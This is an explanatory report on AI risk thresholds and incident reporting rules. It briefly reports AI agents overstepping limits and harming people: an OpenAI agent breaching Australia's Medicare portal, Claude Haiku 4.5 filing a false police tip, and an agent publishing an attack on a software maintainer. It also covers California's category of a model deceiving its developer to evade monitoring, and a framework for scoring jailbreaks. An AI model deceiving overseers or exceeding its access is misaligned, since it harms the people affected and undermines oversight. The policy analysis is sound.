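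From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which contain the compute and revenue figures. No such review is scheduled for the casualty figure in the definition of catastrophic risk.

### China and the bills in Congress

China has so far graded AI risk through non-binding guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, contains principles for grading risk by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Binding rules may follow. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

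Chinese researchers have also defined risk levels. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone. American developers reported the same problem that year. The grading is the lab's own, and no Chinese company has to act on it.

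By December 4, 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Any of the three would change who makes the final determination, which laws in Europe and California still leave to the developer.

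### What a developer must report, and when

After an incident, a developer has to work out whether it must report the event and by when. The EU calls a reportable event a "serious incident", and California calls it a "critical safety incident".

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
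| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

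All of these periods start when the developer learns of the incident or determines that it has happened, not when it happens.

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, caused either by an outsider stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by the developer losing control of the model. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is the only kind that doesn't require harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

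Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies Heron's weights and the developer notices the next day. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report the theft. SB 53 requires no report, because nobody has been injured. If the thieves use Heron against a hospital six months later and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident, but the developer may have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

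The standards of proof differ too. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that the European rules also cover indirect causes, and that a signatory to the Code can report when a link between the model and the harm is only reasonably likely or, after a death, suspected. This is sensible for the first few days, when a company rarely knows exactly what happened.

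The statute exempts California's reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in January 2027.

### Eight criteria for grading an incident

Gomez and colleagues examined when an AI incident needs a response from more than one country. They drew on the European and Californian rules and on incident systems in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and turned eight criteria into a flowchart with three possible outcomes. **Escalate** means that countries should mobilise together, **alert** means sharing information or offering help, and **discard** means that no international response is needed, though a national one may be.

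One test case for the flowchart is a January 2026 incident at Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed Moltbook database and got into it within three minutes. They could see about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. An intruder could have used the tokens to impersonate agents, some of which had permission to spend money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from the researchers.

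| Criterion | What the assessor checks | Answer for Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI part of the chain of causes? | Yes, with low to medium confidence |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules exclude this field, for example the military? | No |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has a model given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, or has a developer lost the confirmed ability to shut a system down? | No |
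| 4. Pattern | Has there been a recent incident with the same root cause? | No |
| 5a. Type of harm | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | Yes, to privacy and finances |
| 5b. Severity | Is the harm at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | No, level 2 to 3 |
| 6. Spread | Has harm crossed borders, or is it spreading in a way that needs action abroad? | No |
| 7. Permanence | Does irreversible harm affect other countries? | No |
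| 8. Near miss | Could it have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? | Yes, so the result is an alert |

A "yes" on immediate triggers, severity, spread or permanence normally leads to escalation. If the assessor finds a pattern, the related incidents go through the remaining steps together, with their harms added up.

The alert seems right, since nobody is known to have exploited the flaw and other platforms could learn from it. But the assessors' answer on cross-border harm is questionable. An incident escalates if confirmed harm has occurred in two or more countries. The assessors had already accepted that there was harm to privacy, and the 35,000 email addresses almost certainly belonged to people in more than one country. Someone who counted exposure itself as harm would have escalated the incident. An assessor would need Moltbook's access logs to tell whether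 an intruder got in before Wiz did, and an outside assessor would not have them.

### How the criteria performed on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues escalated five of the ten incidents: a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, the mass production of sexualised images of real people with xAI's Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and Russia's spreading of propaganda online for AI models to learn from. They issued alerts for two others, Moltbook and an AI agent that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. They discarded an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had established that AI played a part, Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, and a school shooting in British Columbia.

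The test is useful for finding gaps, but it is weaker evidence of whether the criteria would work in an emergency. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and graded them, and one of the two Russian incidents is part of the other.

The team also graded some incidents inconsistently. It put the combined harm from the Grok images at level 3 in its table of results and at level 4 to 5 in its discussion. It graded psychological harm at level 4 in the table but said elsewhere that no category had reached that level. It discarded the Gaza case because of a military exclusion, although its framework excludes no field. The Grok and chatbot cases escalated anyway, because the harm had crossed borders. But level 4 is defined in words, as "serious, potentially lasting impact", and several governments would probably struggle to apply that definition consistently overnight, since one team failed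 to do so without time pressure.

Gomez and colleagues identify three designs that make a rule miss incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model, but usually can't see what the thief does next. The proposed remedy is a short list of events that trigger escalation immediately, like the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must always report.

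They illustrate the danger of waiting with the British Columbia shooting. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the activity did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. Their own flowchart also handles the case poorly. It discarded the case at the first step because AI had not caused the shooting, and it has no good place for incidents in which a developer notices a danger but does not report it.

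Judging each incident separately is another design flaw. A single fake image may do limited harm, but at the peak people were using Grok to make about 6,700 an hour. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", so regulators cannot use it to add such harms together. Gomez and colleagues would combine incidents that share a root cause and occur close together. The window is about 30 days when the cause is technical, such as a shared model, 60 days when the cause is a similar way of using AI, and 90 days when different models independently show the same behaviour.

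Those windows are fairly short. European financial regulators use six months for related computer failures. The Russian campaign lasted about two years, and Gomez and colleagues concede that the chain breaks if the next incident arrives after the window closes. One company also can't see its rivals' incidents, so they conclude that in practice only a central body with data from many developers could spot most of these patterns.

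Continuous harm is even harder to handle. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Under the flowchart, that would be a permanent international escalation, which would soon become meaningless. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises abnormally, but that requires an agreed normal rate, and each developer now implicitly sets its own.

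The last flaw is to define a threshold in legal terms that nobody can test quickly. Gomez and Machado's example, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, is the EU's "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". An engineer on a night shift can't decide whether such an infringement has occurred, a question that can take a court months of argument to settle. In their summary, they recommend agreeing on measurable stand-ins before an incident occurs.

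EU rules for banks and other financial firms already set numerical thresholds for incidents. A computer failure in a critical service can count as major if it affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. These figures are somewhat arbitrary, since a failure that affects 99,000 clients is hardly less worrying, but the person on duty can check whether a failure exceeds them.

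### Scores for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework falls between a verbal scale and a numerical one. It grades jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and covers those that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the draft before then.

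An assessor gives a jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on each of four components.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
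| Ease of discovery | Needs large sums, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The assessor combines them into a rating from low to critical.

Numerical scores make it easier to see where assessors disagree. Two assessors who disagree about whether a jailbreak is "serious" may mean different things by the word, but if one scores it 2 for ease of deployment and the other scores it 3, they know they disagree about how much skill an attacker needs. The scores are still verbal judgements, though, and nothing shows that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 2 to 3, so adding them up is a little dubious.

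For example, a hypothetical jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 for each other component totals 10. Another that scores 3 for capability gain and 2 for each other component totals 9, but it unlocks far more dangerous help. The Forum deals with this by making capability gain the most important component, which limits how far the others can raise or lower the final rating.

The baseline also changes over time. A jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain if attackers could do just as well with tools they already have, so the same jailbreak could score 2 this year and 0 in 2028. This suits a security team deciding what to fix first, but it would suit a regulator less well because a moving baseline can hide a rise in total risk. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar severity scale, developed with its partners, and Tom's Hardware reports that it also used a moving baseline.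 The Forum's members are AI developers, so the companies whose models would be rated have had a large part in designing the scale.

### Two incidents reported late

An incident can stay unreported for months. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear about it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

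In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and other reports describe the police's anger at the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission.

A delay like this can arise because the developer doesn't notice the event, or because it notices but has no rule requiring it to report. The Philadelphia complaint refers to both detection and reporting, and better reporting criteria could not have shortened the time before Anthropic knew. The Medicare dates are less informative. If OpenAI found the breach in June, the fault lies with its criteria or whoever applied them, but if it found the breach in September, the fault lies with its monitoring. Fortune reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving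 agents, most of them from May or June. OpenAI may have found these old incidents in its logs, or it may have known about them for months.

Even with perfect detection, the two cases would probably not have met the reporting criteria. Neither involved a reported death or injury, and neither came near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so SB 53's 15-day reporting period would not have started unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes. The European rules might have covered a breach of medical privacy inside the EU, but they do not apply to an Australian portal.

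The flowchart would have worked somewhat better. The false tip resembles the case of the agent that attacked the software maintainer, which received an alert because the same behaviour could do much more harm at a larger scale. There is a good case for an alert on the Medicare breach for the same reason, and perhaps for escalation, because the affected government and the developer were in different countries.

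A law could address both causes by requiring developers to monitor what their agents do on outside systems and by making unauthorised access a reportable event. A smaller change, requiring reports to include the date the developer discovered the incident, would at least show which cause was at work. California's reporting deadline runs from the day of discovery, but the only date its statute requires in a report is that of the incident itself. The state therefore can't tell whether a developer that reported late was slow to discover the incident or slow to report it.

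## What it takes to state a threshold as a number

A threshold stated fully in numbers needs an amount of harm, a probability and a period of time. Most figures cover only one or two of these. California's law gives a number of casualties without a probability. The white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that xAI counts an event as catastrophic above 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that Magic's cyber threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Neither company attaches a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI a score of 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, partly because OpenAI attaches no probability to its definition of severe harm.

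### Four ways to write the limit

Let H stand for the number of deaths that one kind of attack causes in a year. Nobody knows H in advance, so a threshold can limit the chance that H is large, the average value of H, or how much a new model raises either.

| What the threshold limits | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability of severe harm | P(H ≥ h) ≤ p |
| Expected harm | E(H) ≤ e |
| Increase in the probability of severe harm | P<sub>1</sub>(H ≥ h) − P<sub>0</sub>(H ≥ h) ≤ δ |
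| Increase in expected harm | E<sub>1</sub>(H) − E<sub>0</sub>(H) ≤ ε |

Here h is the number of deaths at which harm counts as severe, P(H ≥ h) is the probability that deaths reach that number within the year, and p is the highest acceptable probability. E(H) is expected harm, the sum of each possible number of deaths multiplied by its probability, and e is the highest acceptable expected harm. The subscript 1 means the developer releases the model, and 0 means it does not. The permitted increases are δ and ε.

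A limit on probability and a limit on expected harm can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose one model carries a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another carries a 1-in-10 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100. Expected harm is ten deaths a year for each, so a limit on expected harm would pass both or fail both. But if a regulator limits the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people to 1 in 10,000, only the first model fails.

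In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) generally prefer to limit the increase in risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. If each company's baseline included the models it expected its rivals to release, every company could justify recklessness by pointing to the others.

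A numerical threshold needs a time period too. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months, which suits the business cycle, but a twelve-month count would miss a biological weapon that took a group several years to develop. A regulator must also decide how many dangers one figure covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now offset a higher risk from debris with a lower risk from blast.

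### Figures from aviation and nuclear safety

The US aviation limit for failures that prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. It defines probability with a number but severity only in words. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have one such failure about every hundred years.

According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Industries with two such limits often require operators whose risk falls between them to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

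The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly probability of 10<sup>-5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup> for an accident that kills 10 × N people. The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, whereas a constant limit on expected harm would cut it tenfold.

Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable, so an AI developer can't simply look up the right figure. The yearly probability they accept for an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most seem to have copied their limits from another industry or country, and few have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Shipping regulators, an exception, used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, then applied that ratio to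 ships. This method would work less well for AI because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

### The case for risk thresholds, and how to use them

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they address harm to society directly, while capability thresholds address a proxy for it. Risk thresholds also allow different dangers to be compared in a common unit. A company with separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may be accepting ten times as much risk from one as from the other without knowing it. Risk estimates alone would reveal this, as Koessler and colleagues concede, but a limit set in advance also commits the company to acting on the estimate.

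The main argument against numerical thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There is a lack of past incidents, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split, since companies know what their models can do and governments know more about who might attack. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers use risk thresholds mainly to set their capability thresholds. A developer would first set the acceptable level of risk. It would then build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to harm, starting with a few important scenarios if it can't cover them all. Finally, it would set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. The developer would rely mainly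 on this capability threshold when deciding what to do with a particular model.

They would also let developers compare a direct estimate of risk with the limit, but only as one consideration among several. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but this wouldn't automatically block the release.

This procedure could loosen a capability threshold as well as tighten it. Koessler and colleagues think companies have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm is. A threshold set that way may be too strict if, for example, few attackers would have access to the model.

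### An example that depends on the number of attempts

As an invented example, suppose a regulator tolerates a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and a new model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points. Let n be the number of attempts in a year, and let s<sub>0</sub> and s<sub>1</sub> be the chance of success per attempt without and with the model. If attempts are independent and each has a chance s of success, the yearly chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>. The model raises that yearly chance by (1 − s<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n</sup> − (1 − s<sub>1</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to n × (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>0</sub>) when success is rare.

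| Attempts a year | Rise in the yearly chance of an attack | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 points | Yes |
| 20 | about 0.4 points | No |
| 200 | about 4 points | No |

The model passes if there are five attempts a year and fails if there are six, but nobody has measured how many attempts occur each year. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) includes the frequency of attempts among the assumptions that modellers need to keep tracking.

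The table also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. Suppose that without the model there are two attempts a year, each with a 0.05% chance of success, and with the model there are four, each with a 0.07% chance. The success rate still rises by only 0.02 points, but the yearly chance of a successful attack rises by 0.18 points, from about 0.10% to 0.28%, so a model that passed with two attempts now fails.

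The success rate per attempt is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it was below 0.02%, a researcher would have to see about 15,000 attempts in a row fail. Assessors can instead split an attempt into stages and estimate each one. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages for a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They suggest giving each stage to a separate assessor, which would make it harder for a company to deliberately produce a low overall estimate.

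Suppose an attacker without the model has a 20% chance of getting through each of five stages. The chance of getting through all five is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.032%. If the model raises the chance at one stage from 20% to 32.5%, the overall chance becomes 0.052%, which is the 0.02-percentage-point rise in the example. By the usual rules of trial design, researchers could probably detect this with about 190 people in each group. If the model instead raises the chance at every stage from 20% to 22%, the overall chance rises by almost the same amount, but a trial of any one stage would need about 6,500 people in each group to detect the improvement. A model that helps a little at every stage could therefore be as dangerous as one that helps a lot at one stage, and much harder to detect.

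A developer following Koessler and colleagues' advice would run this calculation in reverse to find a capability threshold. If the model helps with only one stage and there are two attempts a year, the risk reaches the 0.1-point limit when success at that stage rises from 20% to 51%. With 20 attempts the figure is 23%, and with 200 it is 20.3%. The number of attempts is still unknown, but it now affects where the developer sets the capability threshold. This is some improvement, because people can argue about the number before a finished model is waiting for release.

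The example allows a rise of 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, in the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack. If such an attack means 1,000 deaths, that is a thousand times the most lenient limit that regulators in other industries call acceptable, which is 1 in a million a year. The comparison is rough, because those limits cover activities such as transporting dangerous goods, not a product used worldwide. But with a limit of 1 in a million and 20 attempts a year, the model could raise the success rate by only 0.000005 percentage points, which is too small for any realistic trial to detect.

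Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common thresholds from expected harm by separating the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a numerical floor.

### Tiers based on expected harm

One way to cope with rough estimates is to sort models into broad tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting where experts from government, industry, academia and civil society discussed a possible common standard. Each tier would cover a range of expected harm. A company would estimate the chance that its model causes a given amount of harm, in deaths or dollars, and find the tier on a grid of probability against severity.

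In their illustration, a fairly minor harm might be acceptable at an 85% chance but not at 95%, and a serious harm might be acceptable at a 1% chance but not at 5%. A single limit on expected harm could produce all four judgments only if the serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. Someone still has to choose that ratio and assign numbers to "minor" and "serious".

Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer so that a borderline model isn't placed in too low a tier. The buffer would be larger where measurement is poorer and in the higher tiers, where a mistake would be more serious. This works well for moderate errors. But in the example above, the estimates run from 0.04 to 4 points, and a buffer wide enough for that hundredfold range could cover several tiers.

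Numerical tiers would also let a company estimate how much each safeguard costs and how much it reduces the risk, then choose any combination that brings the model down to an acceptable tier. Caputo and colleagues give the made-up case of a technique that reduces misuse by 10% and costs $500,000. With 20 attempts a year, the developer would have to cut the added risk from 0.4 points to 0.1. If each safeguard removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the developer would need 14 of them, costing $7 million in total. A regulator that doesn't trust companies to make such trade-offs could instead require particular safeguards, such as strong protection against theft of the model, whatever they cost.

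Caputo and colleagues think numerical thresholds could work best in cybersecurity, because organisations already report many incidents and AI will probably cause small harms by attacking weak systems before it causes large ones by attacking strong ones. Where the margin of error is unacceptably large, as it may be for loss of control, they suggest using scenarios instead, so their standard would define tiers for some of the worst dangers in words. The top tier would mean that a chosen scenario had fully occurred, and lower tiers would mean that parts of it had.

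They also point out that the public bears the combined risk from all companies. If ten developers each added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, each would be within the tolerance, but the chance would rise by about one percentage point.

### A Bayesian network, step by step

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using a Bayesian network to combine uncertain evidence without reducing it to a single score. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The paper's example is phishing, in which an attacker sends messages that trick people into revealing information or opening something harmful.

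1. The modellers break the threshold down into variables they could measure. They start from a broad statement about AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, and take phishing as one part of it.
2. They give each variable a few possible states and draw the arrows. In the phishing diagram, AI's command of language and the quality of email filters both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.
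3. They fill in the probabilities from test results, incident records and expert opinion. They can treat an expert's estimate as if it were a certain number of observations, so that real data gradually outweighs it.
4. They run the network to get a starting probability for the final outcome.
5. When new evidence arrives, they enter it and the network updates every probability connected to it.
6. They check whether the network matches what specialists know about attacks, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether it would have predicted past incidents.

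The paper's diagram is only an illustration, with no threshold value, but a smaller network shows how the updating works. The paper cites an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in phishing messages from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional messages. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can write phishing messages as well as that system. The chance that an employee clicks is then 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12%, or 33%.

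The model now passes a test that 90% of capable models pass and only 10% of weaker ones do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is capable rises from 50% to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), which is 90%. The chance of a click rises to 0.9 × 54% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 50%. If the limit were 40%, the test result would put the model over it. A filter that stopped half of all phishing messages would lower the chance to about 25%, so the assessor can also estimate how much that safeguard reduces the risk.

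Modellers can also change one input at a time to see which has the largest effect on the result. In the mass-casualty example, this would show that the number of attempts was worth investigating. Modellers would still have to get that number from elsewhere, and the method's main weakness is that it needs so many inputs. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten others of the same kind needs 1,024 separate probabilities if the modellers make no simplifying assumptions. Nobody has yet developed a standard way to turn an AI model's test scores into probabilities.

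There is better data on phishing than on most dangers, but it is still hard to interpret. One industry group counted about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The count alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI, and according to the paper, industry reports may overstate threats to increase demand for security products.

### Objections and replies

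Verbal and numerical thresholds both depend on a guess about the number of attempts. A developer who decides that a 0.02-point improvement is too small to count as "meaningful" help has, at a tolerance of 0.1 points, effectively assumed that there are no more than five attempts a year. The most common objection to numerical thresholds is that they create false precision, and a rise of "0.4 points" does sound like a measurement, although in the example it depends on such a guess. Stating the number at least lets other people see what they would have to dispute.

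Developers can also publish a range. In the example it would run from 0.04 to 4 points, which is honest but awkward because the tolerance lies inside it. If the developer thought 2, 20 and 200 attempts were equally likely, its average estimate would be about 1.5 points, far above the tolerance, and about 90% of that would come from the 200-attempt case. Yet it would also see a one-in-three chance that the model was within the tolerance. The developer would need a separate rule for acting on such a range.

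Adding detail to a risk model does not necessarily improve the estimate. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, report doubts about whether the available data can support complex risk models. The number of possible relationships between quantities grows quickly, from 10 pairs in a model with five quantities to 45 in a model with ten. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that gets better at writing malware probably gets better at avoiding detection too.

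**Few past events.** Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to learn from. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities, which shows that a long record of disasters isn't essential. But engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system has far more uses and can fail in ways nobody has thought of. Workshop participants pointed out that modellers can cover only some of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. Showing that an AI model is below a threshold requires an upper bound, so a model that passes on the included scenarios may still be too dangerous.

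Most risk models describe one likely attack against one set of defences, but real attackers change their methods when defenders respond, sometimes within hours. A standard Bayesian network can't represent this back-and-forth directly, because its arrows can't form a loop. The practical response is to update the model often. The workshop participants generally thought that updates should happen after a new attack campaign or the arrival of a much more capable AI system, not only on fixed dates. They also worried that the field has too few people and too little money to keep up.

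A developer could justify releasing the model in the example just by arguing for five attempts a year instead of six. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this uncertainty to get the result they want and make it look plausible. Thresholds stated in vague words leave at least as much room for manipulation, but a calculation may be more persuasive to people who can't check it. Outside assessors would help, and Jackson and colleagues argue that an organisation should not both provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some modellers have begun using AI systems to simulate expert opinion because suitable human experts are scarce. This is cheaper but circular, because it relies on AI systems to estimate how dangerous such systems are.

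People can only partly check numerical estimates later, although defenders of numbers also cite this as an advantage. If a model added 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, there would still be about a 66% chance of ten years passing without an attack caused by it. At 0.4 points, the chance would be 96%. A decade without such an attack would therefore be very weak evidence about which estimate was right.

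The individual parts of an estimate are easier to check than the whole. Researchers can test how much an AI model helps novices with one stage of an attack, and intelligence agencies may learn something about how many groups are trying. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking parts in this way and recording every assumption, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. They also suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. Two risk models might give different estimates of the total harm but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most, and a company could act on that result without knowing the exact risk.

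### How far experts would rely on the numbers

In an autumn 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They gave only moderate support to making thresholds numerical or expressing them as numerical ranges, with an average of 0.62. About 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any statement. Experts agreed much more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56).

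| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable estimation methods makes risk thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| Developers should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should not lead to a strict rule, because estimates are unreliable | 0.00 |

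The experts therefore wanted developers to consider risk estimates even though they doubted the methods behind them. They were noticeably less supportive of using those estimates to set capability thresholds, the use Koessler and colleagues put first. Their average score for strict rules, which would let a risk threshold block a release automatically, was zero, so they had no overall preference for or against such rules.

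The survey has some limits. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so people who reject the approach had less chance to say so. The results are also two years old, and opinions may have changed as companies gained experience with their frameworks.

Respondents outside the private sector mildly agreed that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, with an average of 0.70, while those in the private sector averaged −0.08.

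## How a level is decided when evidence is sparse

Before a release, a developer usually has some test scores, some expert opinions and a record of how its previous model did. These often conflict. Whether the developer raises the model's level depends partly on the evidence and partly on what it does by default when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Two defaults

When evidence is sparse, a developer can either wait for proof that a model has reached a level before escalating, or escalate unless it has ruled the level out. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a kind of test suited to each approach. A poor score on a rule-out test shows that the model is below the level, while a good score on a rule-in test shows that the model has reached it. Rule-in tests have a higher bar and usually involve trials with human participants, which makes them harder to run. Most of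 Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. A developer that waits for proof but runs only rule-out tests will never escalate, because no score on them counts as proof.

In Anthropic's long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules the higher level out, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything in between calls for more evaluation. A model that scores 65% stays at the lower level if the developer is waiting for proof, but moves up if the developer has to rule the higher level out first. More testing may settle the question. Until then, the public bears the risk of too few safeguards if the model stays at the lower level, and customers face restrictions they may not need if it moves up.

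When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it explained that its policy required it to apply a higher standard to any model that had reached a threshold and to any model it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one.

### How likely is likely enough?

Let p be the probability that Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, has reached its upper level. Let C be the burden of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the loss from leaving a dangerous model at the lower level.

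| | Heron has reached the level | Heron has not reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer escalates | 0 | C |
| Developer does not escalate | L | 0 |

The expected cost of escalating is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of not escalating is p × L. Escalating is cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, so the developer should escalate when

p > C / (C + L).

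If missing a real case is 50 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, then C = 1, L = 50 and the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. At that probability, one model in 51 is dangerous, and escalating all 51 does as much harm as escalating none, because needless safeguards on 50 models are as bad as missing the one dangerous model.

Demanding proof that a model has reached a risk level before adding safeguards implies that needless safeguards are worse than a missed danger. A cut-off of 95% probability makes sense only if they are 19 times worse, and even a cut-off of 50% makes sense only if the two are equally bad. Either would be hard to defend when the missed danger is a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

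The formula assumes that the safeguards would prevent the whole loss. If they would prevent only half, the cut-off rises to 3.8%. Someone also has to choose L, which is about as hard as choosing a numerical risk tolerance. But the choice doesn't affect the result very much, since any L from 20 to 100 gives a cut-off between about 1% and 5%.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a safety buffer into the threshold itself, which has a similar effect.

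### A test that leaves the decision unchanged

Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that Heron has reached the upper level. It then runs a test that 90% of models at that level pass, as do 60% of models below it. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models like Heron.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
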